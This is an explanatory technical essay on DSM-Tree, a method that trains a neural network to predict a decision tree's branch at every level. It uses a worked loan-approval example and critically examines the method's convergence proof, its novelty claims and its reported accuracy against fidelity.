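# Distilling a Decision Tree into a Neural Network That Imitates Its Path: What Becomes of the Tree's Transparency

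## Decision trees, neural networks and distillation

Decision trees and neural networks both use past cases to predict new ones. A bank might use either to decide which loan applications to grant. The tree decides by applying a few tests that a loan officer can read. The network multiplies and adds a great many numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and it can train a network to imitate a tree. The network may imitate the tree closely without being as transparent.

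### Decision trees

Blockeel, Devos and colleagues (2023), in *Decision trees*, define a decision tree as a procedure that performs tests on an input, with each result determining the next test, until the output is certain. Each branching point is called a node, and its node test most often compares one variable with a threshold. A case starts at the first node, the root, and turns left or right at each node until it reaches a leaf, which holds an answer. The level of a turn is the number of turns before it, so the turn at the root is at level 0. The path is the series of turns from root to leaf.

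Take an invented tree for loan applications, with all amounts in thousands and "yes" always meaning left. The root asks whether income is below 40. Node A, on the left, asks whether savings are below 5 (yes: refuse; no: grant). Node B, on the right, asks whether debt is below 20 (yes: grant; no: refuse). The tree has four leaves:

| Path | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | income below 40, savings below 5 | refuse |
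| left, right | income below 40, savings 5 or more | grant |
| right, left | income 40 or more, debt below 20 | grant |
| right, right | income 40 or more, debt 20 or more | refuse |

An applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10 goes left at the root, because 38 is below 40, and right at node A, because 8 is not below 5, which leads to the answer "grant". The debt doesn't affect the result, because node B, which tests it, is on the other side of the tree. According to Blockeel and colleagues, people call trees interpretable because their computations are short and simple, like this one. However, a tree with hundreds of leaves is surely harder to follow than one with four.

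People rarely write such trees by hand. Learning algorithms such as CART (1984) grow them from past cases, one node at a time. At each node, the algorithm tries the available variables and thresholds and keeps the test that splits the cases into the two groups with the most uniform outcomes. For classification, CART measures uniformity by Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome in a group. It equals 0 when all members of the group have the same outcome.

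Suppose that six of ten past borrowers repaid and four did not. The impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A split at income 40 puts four borrowers on the left, one of whom repaid, and six on the right, five of whom repaid. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.32. A split at debt 20 makes two groups of five, with four repayers in one and two in the other, for an average of 0.40. The income split has the lower impurity, so it becomes the root test. The same search then repeats within each group, and it ends when all the group's borrowers have the same outcome, when the group is too small to split sensibly, or when the tree reaches a depth limit.

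This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step without considering how that affects later splits. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives an example from data on one-year survival after a heart attack. CART first splits on a score for the motion of the heart wall, because that is the best single split. A non-greedy method finds a clearly better tree by using different wall-motion thresholds depending on whether there is fluid around the heart. But finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset, so most software uses a greedy method.

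A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the cases, and the test at each node is chosen from a random selection of candidates. For classification, the forest's answer is the majority vote of its trees. This answer is usually more accurate than a single tree's, but no single path explains it.

### Neural networks

A feed-forward neural network passes its inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to produce an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

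A toy network for the loan applicant might have two hidden units. The first computes 0.1 × 38 + 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 − 3 = 2.8. The second computes −0.1 × 38 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. The output unit combines them as 1.5 × 2.8 − 2 × 0 − 2 = 2.2, and the sigmoid function converts 2.2 into a probability of 0.90 for "grant". Nothing in this arithmetic corresponds to a test like "income below 40". Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) warn beginners in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that hidden units have no designated features to detect, but pick up patterns in the data that people may later recognise as features.

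The weights start out more or less random, and gradient descent improves them. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

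If the right answer for the applicant is "grant" (a target of 1), the slope of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to the output weight of 1.5 is (0.90 − 1) × 2.8 = −0.28. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.528, and the network's next output for this applicant is slightly closer to 1. Training repeats such steps many thousands of times over many cases.

Gradient descent cannot adjust an ordinary tree's thresholds because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the loss unchanged. If the root's threshold moves from 40 to 40.1, the applicant with income 38 still goes left. The loss jumps only when the threshold crosses an applicant's income. Marton names this lack of usable gradients as a main obstacle to building trees into larger systems that train by gradient descent.

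### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trace the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who fitted a small model to a large ensemble's predictions in 2006, and to Hinton and colleagues, who gave the method its present form in 2015 by training the student on soft targets. A hard target is only the teacher's chosen answer, while a soft target includes the probabilities of all the answers. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a picture whose hard target is "dog" and whose soft target is 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, a millionth for cow and a billionth for car. The student also learns from the soft target that the picture resembles a cat far more than a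 car.

In plain distillation, the loan tree is the teacher and a network is the student. Someone runs a few thousand applicants through the tree, records "grant" or "refuse" for each, and trains the network on those records. The applicants may be real or made up, since the tree supplies the labels, and the network learns the tree's mistakes along with its sound decisions. The training data doesn't include the tree's thresholds or the branches it takes. DSM-Tree, which Ramachandran and Sra introduced in *Trees to Flows and Back* (2026), by contrast, trains the network on the branch the tree takes at every level.

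Most published work distils in the opposite direction, from network to tree, to replace an unreadable model with a readable one. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) credits Craven and Shavlik with the first such algorithm in the mid-1990s. The algorithm labelled examples with a trained network's answers and trained a decision tree on them.

The best-known later example is Frosst and Hinton's *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). They argued that the role of one hidden unit is very hard to understand in isolation because its effect depends on all the other units in its layer, whereas a tree's classification depends on a short sequence of decisions about the input itself. Their network reached 99.21% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their tree was "soft": each node computes a probability of turning right,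 which makes gradient descent possible, and the model's answer comes from the most probable leaf. A soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when the network's predictions were mixed in, which closed about half of the gap. However, this tree is considerably harder to read than one with tests such as "income below 40", because each of its nodes tests a weighted sum over a whole image.

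Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) had the same aim in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They trained a network to keep a simulated power grid running by switching its connections, then grew a tree of 100 leaves from the network's choices. In test states, the tree chose the network's top-ranked action 78.3% of the time and one of its top three 99.9% of the time. The tree also kept the grid running longer, for an average of 4,728 steps against the network's 3,884, which shows that a distilled model can differ from the original and perform better.

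### Answers, paths, reasons and mechanism

A network that learns from a decision tree could copy any of four things. It copies the tree's answers if it gives the same output for the same input. It copies the paths if it takes the same branch as the tree at every level. It copies the reasons if each branch it takes depends on what the tree tests at that node, such as whether income is below 40. It copies the mechanism if its internal computation also runs a sequence of tests, with each result selecting the next test.

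Two models can have the same accuracy, the share of cases in which a model matches the true label, without giving the same answers. Both can be right 97% of the time but wrong about different people. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks with different training histories. In the 16 pairs that came to match in accuracy, the two networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual cases. Output fidelity reflects such disagreements because it is the share of cases in which student and teacher give the same answer, right or wrong. Path fidelity is stricter and is the share of cases in which they take the same turn at every level.

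Two decision trees can give the same answer for every input but reach it by different paths. Suppose the loan tree is rearranged so that the root tests savings, both nodes below it test income, and a debt test follows wherever income is 40 or more. Every applicant gets the same answer as before, but the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10 now turns right (savings are not below 5) and then left (income is below 40), the reverse of the original path. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, found that such duplicates are common. On COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest after prison, they counted roughly 12,800 near-optimal trees, of which only about 2,100 differed in their answers. Training a network on answers alone gives it no information about which of the equivalent trees produced them.

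Matching the tree's paths also doesn't guarantee that the network follows them for the same reasons. If everyone in the bank's records with income below 40 happens to have debt below 15, and everyone else has more, a network could turn left at level 0 whenever debt is below 15. It could then match the tree on every applicant in the records without using income. The difference shows only when an applicant breaks the pattern. If the applicant's debt rises from 10 to 25 while the income stays at 38, the tree still goes left, then right, and grants the loan. The network goes right at level 0 and, if it then applies node B's test, refuses the loan.

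The power-grid study contains a real case of this sort, at the level of answers. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured which inputs mattered most to each model and found that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which elements were connected where. The two models disagreed on the best action in about a fifth of states, which may account for some of the difference. These importance scores are also hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. Still, it would have been a mistake to treat the tree's tests as the network's reasons.

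The reason for a turn in the tree can also differ from the reason for the answer. The applicant's income determines the turn at the root, but changing income alone would not change the answer, because with a debt of 10 node B also leads to "grant". Savings of 5 or more and debt below 20 are enough for a "grant", yet no path in the loan tree consists of just those two conditions. McTavish and colleagues describe a logical form of a tree that lists every such sufficient condition. An explanation should make clear whether it gives the reason for a turn or for the answer.

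Reasons, finally, do not fix mechanism. Let I, S and D each be 1 if income is below 40, savings are below 5 and debt is below 20 respectively, and 0 otherwise. A network could compute all three at once and obtain its turns from

level 0: I  level 1: I × S + (1 − I) × D

where 1 means left and 0 means right. For the applicant, I = 1, S = 0 and D = 1, so the turns are left and right, as in the tree. They depend on the right facts for every applicant, and raising the debt changes nothing as long as income stays below 40. But this network works out the debt test every time and multiplies the result by zero when it is not needed, whereas the tree never gets to node B at all.

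Networks with the same behaviour can also have much larger internal differences. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that even in simple linear networks, the weights and the hidden units' activity can change continuously while the output stays exactly the same. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain, that give identical responses to every input when the output is read. No amount of input-output data can show which is which, so a claim about mechanism needs evidence from inside the network.

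## Training a network to predict the tree's turn at every level

A tree's answers don't show which path it took, so a network can learn to follow the path only if its training data includes it. DSM-Tree (Discretized Score Matching for Trees) adds the path to the data by splitting each case into several small classification problems, one for each turn the tree takes.

### The training procedure

Three models are trained in sequence. The first is a random forest, which Ramachandran and Sra call the oracle. Theirs had 100 trees with a depth of 15. The forest learns from the true labels, then predicts a label for every case in the dataset. A single decision tree of the same depth learns from these pseudo-labels and becomes the teacher. Finally, the student network learns to predict the teacher's turns.

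The forest's labels may be less noisy than the original labels, but the benefit here is probably small because the forest labels the same cases it learned from. Trees of depth 15 can come close to memorising a small dataset, so most of the forest's labels will match the original ones. The student's loss doesn't include the original labels.

For a case x and a level j, the target turn d\*(x, j) is 0 if the teacher sends x left at that level and 1 if it sends x right. If x has already reached a leaf by then, the target is a blank, written ⊥. In the loan tree, the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10 has the targets d\*(x, 0) = 0 and d\*(x, 1) = 1. If node A were a leaf, this applicant's target at level 1 would be ⊥.

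At each training step the algorithm draws 256 cases at random and, for each case, one level, with all levels equally likely. It runs the case down the teacher tree to find the target turn. The student, M, receives the case and the level and outputs a probability for left and a probability for right. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's turn. If the student gives a probability of 0.7 to our applicant's right turn at level 1, the loss is 0.36. If it gives only 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Over all cases and levels, training tries to minimise

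loss = average over x and j of m(x, j) × (−log M(x, j)[d\*(x, j)])

Here M(x, j)[d\*(x, j)] is the student's probability for the teacher's turn at level j. The factor m(x, j) is a mask, equal to 1 if the teacher takes a turn at level j and 0 if the case has already reached a leaf. Gradient descent changes only the student's weights, and the teacher's fixed thresholds supply the targets.

As a side effect, the mask gives cases with long paths more weight in the loss. In a tree of depth 15, a case with a path of three turns contributes to the loss at three of the 15 levels, so four-fifths of its draws do not train the student. A case with twelve turns contributes at four times as many levels, although one wrong turn is enough to take either case off its path.

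The student is a small network that represents the level by an embedding, a list of 32 numbers learned during training. It passes this list and the case's variables through two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. Both layers use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's totals using their average and spread within the batch. For the three variables of the loan problem, such a network has about 77,000 adjustable numbers, while the loan tree has three thresholds. Ramachandran and Sra trained for 30,000 steps, or 7.68 million draws, with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. With a dataset of 1,000 cases and a tree of depth 15, each combination of case and level would come up about 512 times.

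### One function for each level

The student receives the case and the level, but not the node that the case has reached. At level 0 this makes no difference, because the root is the only node there. At level 1 the student must produce the correct turn for applicants at node A, which tests savings, and for applicants at node B, which tests debt, and its inputs don't identify the node. Its target at level 1 is therefore a compound condition:

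turn right if income is below 40 and savings are at least 5, or if income is at least 40 and debt is at least 20; otherwise turn left.

| Income | Savings | Debt | Turn at level 0 | Turn at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8 | 10 | left | right |
| 38 | 3 | 10 | left | left |
| 55 | 8 | 10 | right | left |
| 55 | 8 | 30 | right | right |

The applicants in the first and third rows differ only in income, but they take different turns at level 1, even though neither node there tests income. The student has to compute the income test again because its result determines whether savings or debt matters.

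No single weighted sum of the three facts (low income, high savings, high debt) can predict the turn at level 1. An applicant with only low income and high savings should turn right, and so should one with only high debt. An applicant with only low income and high debt should turn left, and so should one with only high savings. Each pair contains each fact exactly once, so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total. It therefore can't put both members of one pair above a cut-off and both members of the other below it. The student needs its hidden layers to combine the income test with the other two.

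A network that received the current node as an input would have an easier task. At node A it would only have to compare savings with 5, and at node B, debt with 20. Each of its turns would correspond to one line of the tree.

The compound conditions grow quickly with depth. A tree has up to 2^j nodes at level j, and the student's function for that level combines all their tests. It also has to reproduce the tests above them, which determine which node's test applies to each case. The function combines up to four tests at level 2, 1,024 at level 10, and 16,384 at level 14, the last level with turns in a tree of depth 15. Real trees have far fewer nodes at such depths, because a thousand cases can't fill thousands of nodes. But each deep node may hold only a handful of cases, which gives the student few examples for locating its threshold.

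The network uses the same weights at every level, including those on income, savings and debt. If it receives the level's embedding alongside these variables, as the paper's description suggests, the level can only shift each first-layer unit's total by a fixed amount. Sharing weights may help the student, because a unit that responds to incomes around 40 for the turn at level 0 is also available at level 1. But it also makes the student harder to read, because no part of the network belongs to a single level or node.

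So even a perfect student has no separate, identifiable test of savings at level 1. It matches the turn that results from the tests at nodes A and B together.

### How the turns become an answer

Ramachandran and Sra give two procedures for applying the trained student to a new case. The one in the main text, Algorithm 4, starts at the root of the teacher tree and moves to the child node on the side to which the student assigns the higher probability. It repeats this at each level until it reaches a leaf, then returns the answer stored there. For our applicant, the student's left and right turns would lead through node A to the leaf marked "grant".

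In this version, the student replaces only the node tests. The algorithm can run without the teacher tree's thresholds, but it still requires the tree's branches and leaf answers. Because the path fully determines the answer, a report that the applicant went left and then right, and that this path leads to "grant", is correct by construction, but it doesn't explain why the student turned left.

It also means that DSM-Tree is not a standalone network. Ramachandran and Sra describe it as a fully differentiable neural network, which is true of the student's probabilities but not of its final answer. That answer comes from picking the more probable turn and looking up a leaf, so it changes in jumps, as the teacher's does.

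Algorithm 6, in the appendix, walks through the tree in the same way but then returns the output of a classifier that the paper doesn't define. If that classifier were a separate network, the path would have no influence on the answer. The student could go left and then right, towards "grant", while the classifier returned "refuse", and the path would not explain the refusal.

Ramachandran and Sra more likely ran Algorithm 4. Their training procedure outputs the student together with the teacher tree, and only Algorithm 4 needs the tree to produce its answer. In the experiments they describe, the student predicts turns from level 0 downwards until the case reaches a leaf. The training loss contains no term for final answers, so the training they describe would not produce the extra classifier.

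### The link to diffusion models

The "score matching" in DSM-Tree's name is a standard way to train diffusion models, which generate data such as images. A program adds noise to real examples in small steps until nothing but noise is left, and a network learns how to reverse the process. To do so it estimates the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the data's probability density. The score points in the direction in which data become more common. If incomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the score at income x is (50 − x)/100. At 38 it is 0.12, which points up towards the mean, and at 60 it is −0.10, which points back down. Score matching trains a network s(x, t) to output the true score s\*(x, t) at every time t of the noising process, by minimising

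average over x and t of w(t) × ‖s(x, t) − s\*(x, t)‖²

where w(t) sets how much each time counts.

Ramachandran and Sra regard decision trees and diffusion models as two descriptions of the same gradual refinement. A tree groups all cases together at its root and divides them more finely at each further level. From the leaves up to the root, the tree loses detail level by level, much as an image loses detail when noise covers it. To turn these separate levels into a continuous process, they imagine inserting extra splits. For example, they would add a split at 7.5 between splits at 10 and 5 on the same variable, then add further splits between those, and so on without end. Under certain assumptions about the inserted splits, the limit is a smooth flow like those diffusion models use.

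One theorem in the paper states that the DSM-Tree loss is the discrete form of the score-matching objective. The proof replaces continuous time with the levels of the tree and the average over time with a sum over levels. To connect the squared error between two scores to the cross-entropy between two turns, Ramachandran and Sra place a double-headed arrow between the two expressions and explain that a turn is the discrete analogue of the score's direction. They state this correspondence without deriving one expression from the other, but still conclude that the two objectives are exactly the same.

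The gap would be hard to close, because a score has one number for each variable, whereas a turn is a single choice between left and right. The paper also defines a tree's density as constant within each region of the partition. The logarithm of a constant has a slope of zero, so the score is zero in every region and gives no information about which way a case should turn. The two kinds of error differ too, since the squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. Both are smallest when the student matches the teacher, but they can rank two imperfect students differently. A smaller mistake is that the proof puts time 0 at the leaves, while the algorithm puts level 0 at the root. Since all levels have equal weight, reversing their order would fix most of this.

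The analogy with diffusion explains the design. DSM-Tree's student takes a case and a level as inputs and trains on levels drawn at random, much as a diffusion network takes a noisy example and a time and trains on times drawn at random. But the student's training is ordinary classification, with left and right as the classes. The analogy doesn't affect how well that training works, and the success of diffusion models on images is no evidence that the student will follow a tree.

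### The convergence guarantee

Ramachandran and Sra also present a guarantee that the student's paths converge to the teacher's. Their Theorem G.5 concerns the gap between the student's loss after training and the lowest loss that any choice of weights could achieve. For T training steps with batches of B cases, d variables and a tree of depth K, they bound this gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

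K × √(d × log(number of leaves / δ)) / √(B × T)

According to Corollary G.7, the probability that student and teacher take the same path on every possible input approaches 1 as training continues and the dataset grows in proportion. This would be a very strong result, because it would cover even applicants unlike anyone in the bank's records. The argument depends on four premises.

**The network can represent the teacher's turns.** This is plausible for a large enough network. A ReLU network can make left and right equally probable at an income of exactly 40, and it can combine several such boundaries into compound conditions. The corollary also requires a loss of exactly zero, which means a probability of exactly 1 for every correct turn. A network with finite weights can approach that probability but never reach it. This is a technicality, since the student only has to make the correct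 turn the more probable one. In practice, two layers of 256 units may not be enough for the deep levels of a particular tree. Ramachandran and Sra assume that the student is large enough but don't show it.

Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best weights for a network with hidden layers, because the loss isn't convex. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so every way down leads to the lowest point. In the toy loan network, swapping the two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so the original and swapped networks have the same loss. Averaging their weights usually gives a network with a higher loss. If the loss were convex, the average could never be worse than the two networks.

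The proof cites a survey for this step, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* by Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016). For losses that are not convex, the survey's theorems bound the average steepness of the loss during training, and the survey states that the gap to the lowest loss has no such bound. With a fixed step size, even the bound on steepness levels off above zero because of noise in the gradients. With suitably shrinking steps, the average steepness goes to zero, but a point where the loss is flat may be a poor local minimum or a plateau. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent with a step size tied to the length of training, whereas the experiments used Adam.

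In practice, wide networks still often reach a very low training loss. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so one has to measure the loss of each trained student.

**The cross-entropy of a turn can exceed log 2.** The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the student gives both turns a probability of 0.5. It rises to 4.61 when the student gives the correct turn a probability of 0.01, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Bound to Disagree* (2026), a paper on how well models carry over to new data, describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the predicted probabilities above some small positive number. A minimum of 0.001, for instance, keeps the loss from exceeding 6.91. The proof could use such a limit in place of log 2, but its constant would be larger.

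Two further problems affect the rate. The proof treats every draw as new evidence, so its bound on the error for new cases shrinks as training gets longer, even if the same 1,000 applicants are drawn repeatedly. The corollary avoids this by letting the dataset grow with the length of training, but the datasets in the experiments stayed the same size. Growing the dataset would be easy because the teacher can label any number of invented applicants, but the published algorithm doesn't do it. The last line of the proof also merges two error terms into a single term that shrinks as the batch size grows, although one of the original terms doesn't. Ignoring constants, this works only if the number of variables is at least about the depth times the batch size, which is 15 × 256 = 3,840 with the experiments' settings.

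Of the four premises, the most important for transparency is that **a low average loss on the data gives matching paths for every possible input**. A better optimiser would not make this true, because the average does not measure how the student behaves on inputs that the data never include. If debt and income go together in the bank's records, as in the earlier example, a student that uses debt in place of income at level 0 can have a loss arbitrarily close to zero, yet it will turn the wrong way for an applicant with income 38 and debt 25. The proof relies on this premise when it goes from turns that match "almost surely", meaning with probability 1 for cases drawn from the data's distribution, to turns that match for all x.

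A more modest guarantee follows directly from the loss. A student takes a wrong turn only if it gives the correct turn a probability of 0.5 or less, and then the loss for that turn is at least log 2. So log 2 is a lower limit on the loss of a wrong turn, where the proof used it as an upper limit on every loss. Adding up over the K levels gives

share of cases whose path differs from the teacher's ≤ K × average loss / log 2

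For a tree of depth 15, an average loss of 0.001 means at most 2.2% of cases leave the teacher's path. An average loss of 0.01 raises the limit to 22%. This bound requires no assumption about convexity or network size. It applies to the cases over which the loss is averaged, so a bank could compute the loss on a large sample of new applicants and get a reasonable estimate for similar applicants, but not for unusual ones.

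Even if Corollary G.7 held in full, it would cover only the paths the student predicts. A student that matched the teacher on every possible input would respond to every change in income, savings or debt exactly as the teacher does. It could still compute all the conditions at once, like the earlier network that multiplied its test results together, because neither the loss nor the theorem constrains the steps inside the network.

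### Earlier methods that copy more than answers

Ramachandran and Sra write that DSM-Tree is, to their knowledge, the first method to train networks on a tree's complete hierarchical logic rather than only its leaf predictions. They do not cite two earlier methods that come close to doing this.

In *Tree-like Decision Distillation* (2021), Song, Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier to imitate the intermediate decisions of a larger one. They started from the idea that image networks seem to decide from coarse to fine. They examined a 56-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Using the network's features after the first group of layers, they could tell vehicles from animals 80.1% of the time, though always answering "animal" would be right 60% of the time. They could identify the exact class only 34.0% of the time.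 The distinctions became finer in later layers, and the full network identified the class 94.9% of the time.

Song and colleagues built a tree of classes for each of several layers by grouping classes whose features lay close together. They merged branches that the layer couldn't yet separate and used the remaining groups as training targets for the corresponding layer of the student. They attached a small classifier to that layer to train it on these targets, then removed the classifier after training. On a harder task with 100 classes, a 20-layer student reached 71.53% accuracy this way, compared with 70.66% under plain distillation and 69.06% without a teacher.

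This method also trains a network on a hierarchy of decisions, but it differs from DSM-Tree in ways that matter for the claim. The teacher is a neural network, and the tree is a summary that the researchers extracted from its features. The targets depend only on the class of a photograph. Every picture of a dog has the same targets, even if the teacher mistakes it for a truck, so the student doesn't copy the route of an individual case. DSM-Tree's targets come from a real decision tree and follow each case separately. The older method is stricter in one respect, because it requires the coarse distinction to be present at an earlier layer than the fine one, while DSM-Tree doesn't constrain where in the network anything happens.

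*DeepGBM* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2019) challenges the claim more strongly. It deals with gradient-boosted trees, a series of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. To distil a single tree, Ke, Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict which leaf a case reaches. For the loan tree, the network would have four outputs, one for each leaf. Only one sequence of turns leads to each leaf, so a network that predicts the correct leaf has reproduced the tree's complete path.

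Ke and colleagues gave their network only the variables that the tree uses, which rules out some of the substitutes it might otherwise rely on. They expected the network to approximate the tree's structure perfectly because neural networks can approximate any function, which is much the same assumption as the DSM-Tree theorem makes. For large collections of trees, predicting every leaf took too much computation, so they compressed the leaves of several trees into a short list of numbers from which the trees' outputs could be recovered, and trained the network to reproduce that list. This version is not guaranteed to preserve each path exactly. The version for a single tree does train on the whole path, and it came seven years before DSM-Tree.

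DSM-Tree's claim is therefore too broad unless "leaf predictions" means only the answers stored in the leaves. The paper's contribution is a way to learn the path one turn at a time. A network that predicts the leaf of a tree of depth 15 may need as many as 32,768 outputs, while DSM-Tree's student needs two and takes the level as an input. The student also gives a separate probability for each turn, so a user can find the level where its prediction was least certain.

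## How closely the student's answers and paths match the tree's

DSM-Tree trains a network on the turns a decision tree takes, but its published experiments measure how often the network's final answers match the true labels. These results show how much more or less accurate the network is than the tree. They only loosely limit how often the network gives the same answers as the tree or follows the same paths.

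### The published results

Ramachandran and Sra tested the method on five public datasets. German Credit contains good and bad loan risks, and Heart Disease contains patients with and without the disease. Boston Housing has two classes, Abalone (measurements of shellfish) has three, and Digits (small images of handwritten numerals) has ten.

| Dataset | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference in points | Kappa, teacher and student | Correct answers, teacher and student (inferred) |
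|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 84.63% | 81.11% | −3.52 | 0.83, 0.79 | 457 and 438 of 540 |
| German Credit | 65.67% | 64.67% | −1.00 | 0.21, 0.17 | 197 and 194 of 300 |
| Boston Housing | 84.87% | 82.89% | −1.97 | 0.69, 0.66 | 129 and 126 of 152 |
| Heart Disease | 71.60% | 75.31% | +3.70 | 0.39, 0.47 | 58 and 61 of 81 |
| Abalone | 61.80% | 54.07% | −7.73 | 0.40, 0.29 | 775 and 678 of 1,254 |

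Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means a perfect match. The paper's third measure, macro F1, gives each class equal weight and moves in the same direction as accuracy on every dataset.

Ramachandran and Sra write that the student matches its teacher within 2% on four of the five datasets, but their table shows this on only two, German Credit and Boston Housing. The student does better than the teacher on Heart Disease and worse on Digits and Abalone, by 3.5 and 7.7 points. Counting Heart Disease as a match makes three of five, which fits the "most benchmarks" in the paper's introduction but not "four of five".

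The paper doesn't give the sizes of the test sets, but Ramachandran and Sra probably set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, since every percentage would then correspond to a whole number of cases. If so, the gain on Heart Disease is three patients.

An accuracy of 72% measured on 81 patients has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 5 points, which is larger than the student's gain over the tree. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both models classified the same patients, but a gain of three patients is still too small to show that the student is better. At best, the student corrected three of the tree's mistakes and made no new ones. If two equally good models differed on three patients, one of them would be right on all three a quarter of the time.

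The losses on German Credit and Boston Housing are also three cases each, so they are equally weak evidence that the student is worse. The loss on Abalone is real, since the student gave 97 fewer correct answers, which is about three standard errors even if the two models' mistakes overlapped as little as possible. On Digits, the gap of 19 correct answers would be about 1.5 standard errors if the models made their mistakes independently, and more if they mostly made the same mistakes, as one would expect when the student imitates the tree.

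These calculations account only for chance in the choice of test cases. Training is also partly random, because the starting weights and the order of the training cases vary, so another run could produce a better or worse student. Ramachandran and Sra give only one figure per model for DSM-Tree, although they give averages and spreads over five runs for TreeFlow, a data-generating method in the same paper.

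The small loss on German Credit is also weak evidence of a close match, because a student can depart from a teacher that is barely better than chance without losing much accuracy. In that dataset, 700 of 1,000 applicants are good risks, so always answering "good" would be right about 70% of the time, more often than either model. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) reports higher accuracy on the same dataset, with 76.5% for the teacher, a large pretrained model for tables called TabPFN, and 73.0% for its small neural student. That student lost more relative to its teacher but scored higher than both DSM-Tree models, though on a different test split and again in a single run.

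### Accuracy, output fidelity and path fidelity

Accuracy compares each model with the true labels, whereas fidelity compares the two models with each other. Five invented applicants for the loan tree show how far apart these measures can be:

| Applicant | Correct answer | Tree's path and answer | Student's path and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant | left, right: grant | left, right: grant |
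| 2 | grant | left, right: grant | right, left: grant |
| 3 | refuse | left, right: grant | left, left: refuse |
| 4 | grant | right, left: grant | right, right: refuse |
| 5 | refuse | right, right: refuse | right, right: refuse |

The tree is wrong about applicant 3 and the student is wrong about applicant 4, so each is 80% accurate. They give the same answer for applicants 1, 2 and 5, so output fidelity is 60%. They take the same path only for applicants 1 and 5, so path fidelity is 40%.

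*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how two models' accuracies limit how often they can agree. A model with 55% accuracy and one with 95% can agree on at most 60% of cases. Models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained to imitate the other.

The same arithmetic applies to DSM-Tree. On Heart Disease, teacher and student could agree on anything from 38 to 78 of the 81 patients, or 47% to 96%. The range is 30% to 99% on German Credit and 16% to 92% on Abalone. If the student looks up its answers in the tree's leaves, the same path always gives the same answer, so the upper limits also apply to paths. In that case, the student must have taken a different path from the tree on at least 7.7% of the Abalone test cases. There is no lower limit for paths, since a student could in principle reach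 the tree's answers by a different path every time.

Nothing else in the paper narrows these ranges. Ramachandran and Sra report neither output fidelity nor path fidelity, in the main text or the appendix. They also don't compare DSM-Tree with an identical network trained only on the tree's answers. Their experiments therefore can't show that training on turns copies the tree any better than plain distillation does. Both gaps would be easy to fill. The function that supplies the teacher's turns for training can also supply them for the test cases, and then the matches only need to be counted.

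The student's gain in accuracy over the tree on Heart Disease shows that it is an imperfect copy, although Ramachandran and Sra present the gain as a demonstration that the student has acquired the tree's complete hierarchical structure. A perfect copy would have had exactly the tree's accuracy, so the student must have left the tree's path for at least three patients. A doctor might still welcome the better answers.

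### How wrong turns affect paths and answers

Path fidelity is a demanding measure because a single wrong turn breaks a path. If the student takes the correct turn 98% of the time at each level, and its errors at different levels are independent, the probability that it follows a path of 15 turns is

0.98^15 ≈ 0.74

A student that gets one turn in fifty wrong would leave the tree's path in about a quarter of cases with 15 turns and about 10% of cases with five. To reach 95% path fidelity over 15 turns, it would have to get 99.7% of its turns right.

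The errors probably cluster somewhat, because the student has to work out the income test again at every lower level, and an applicant whose income is very close to 40 can cause errors at all of them. Path fidelity over 15 levels would be 98% if all the errors fell on the same few cases, and 70% if no case ever had two errors. The 74% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore near the pessimistic end.

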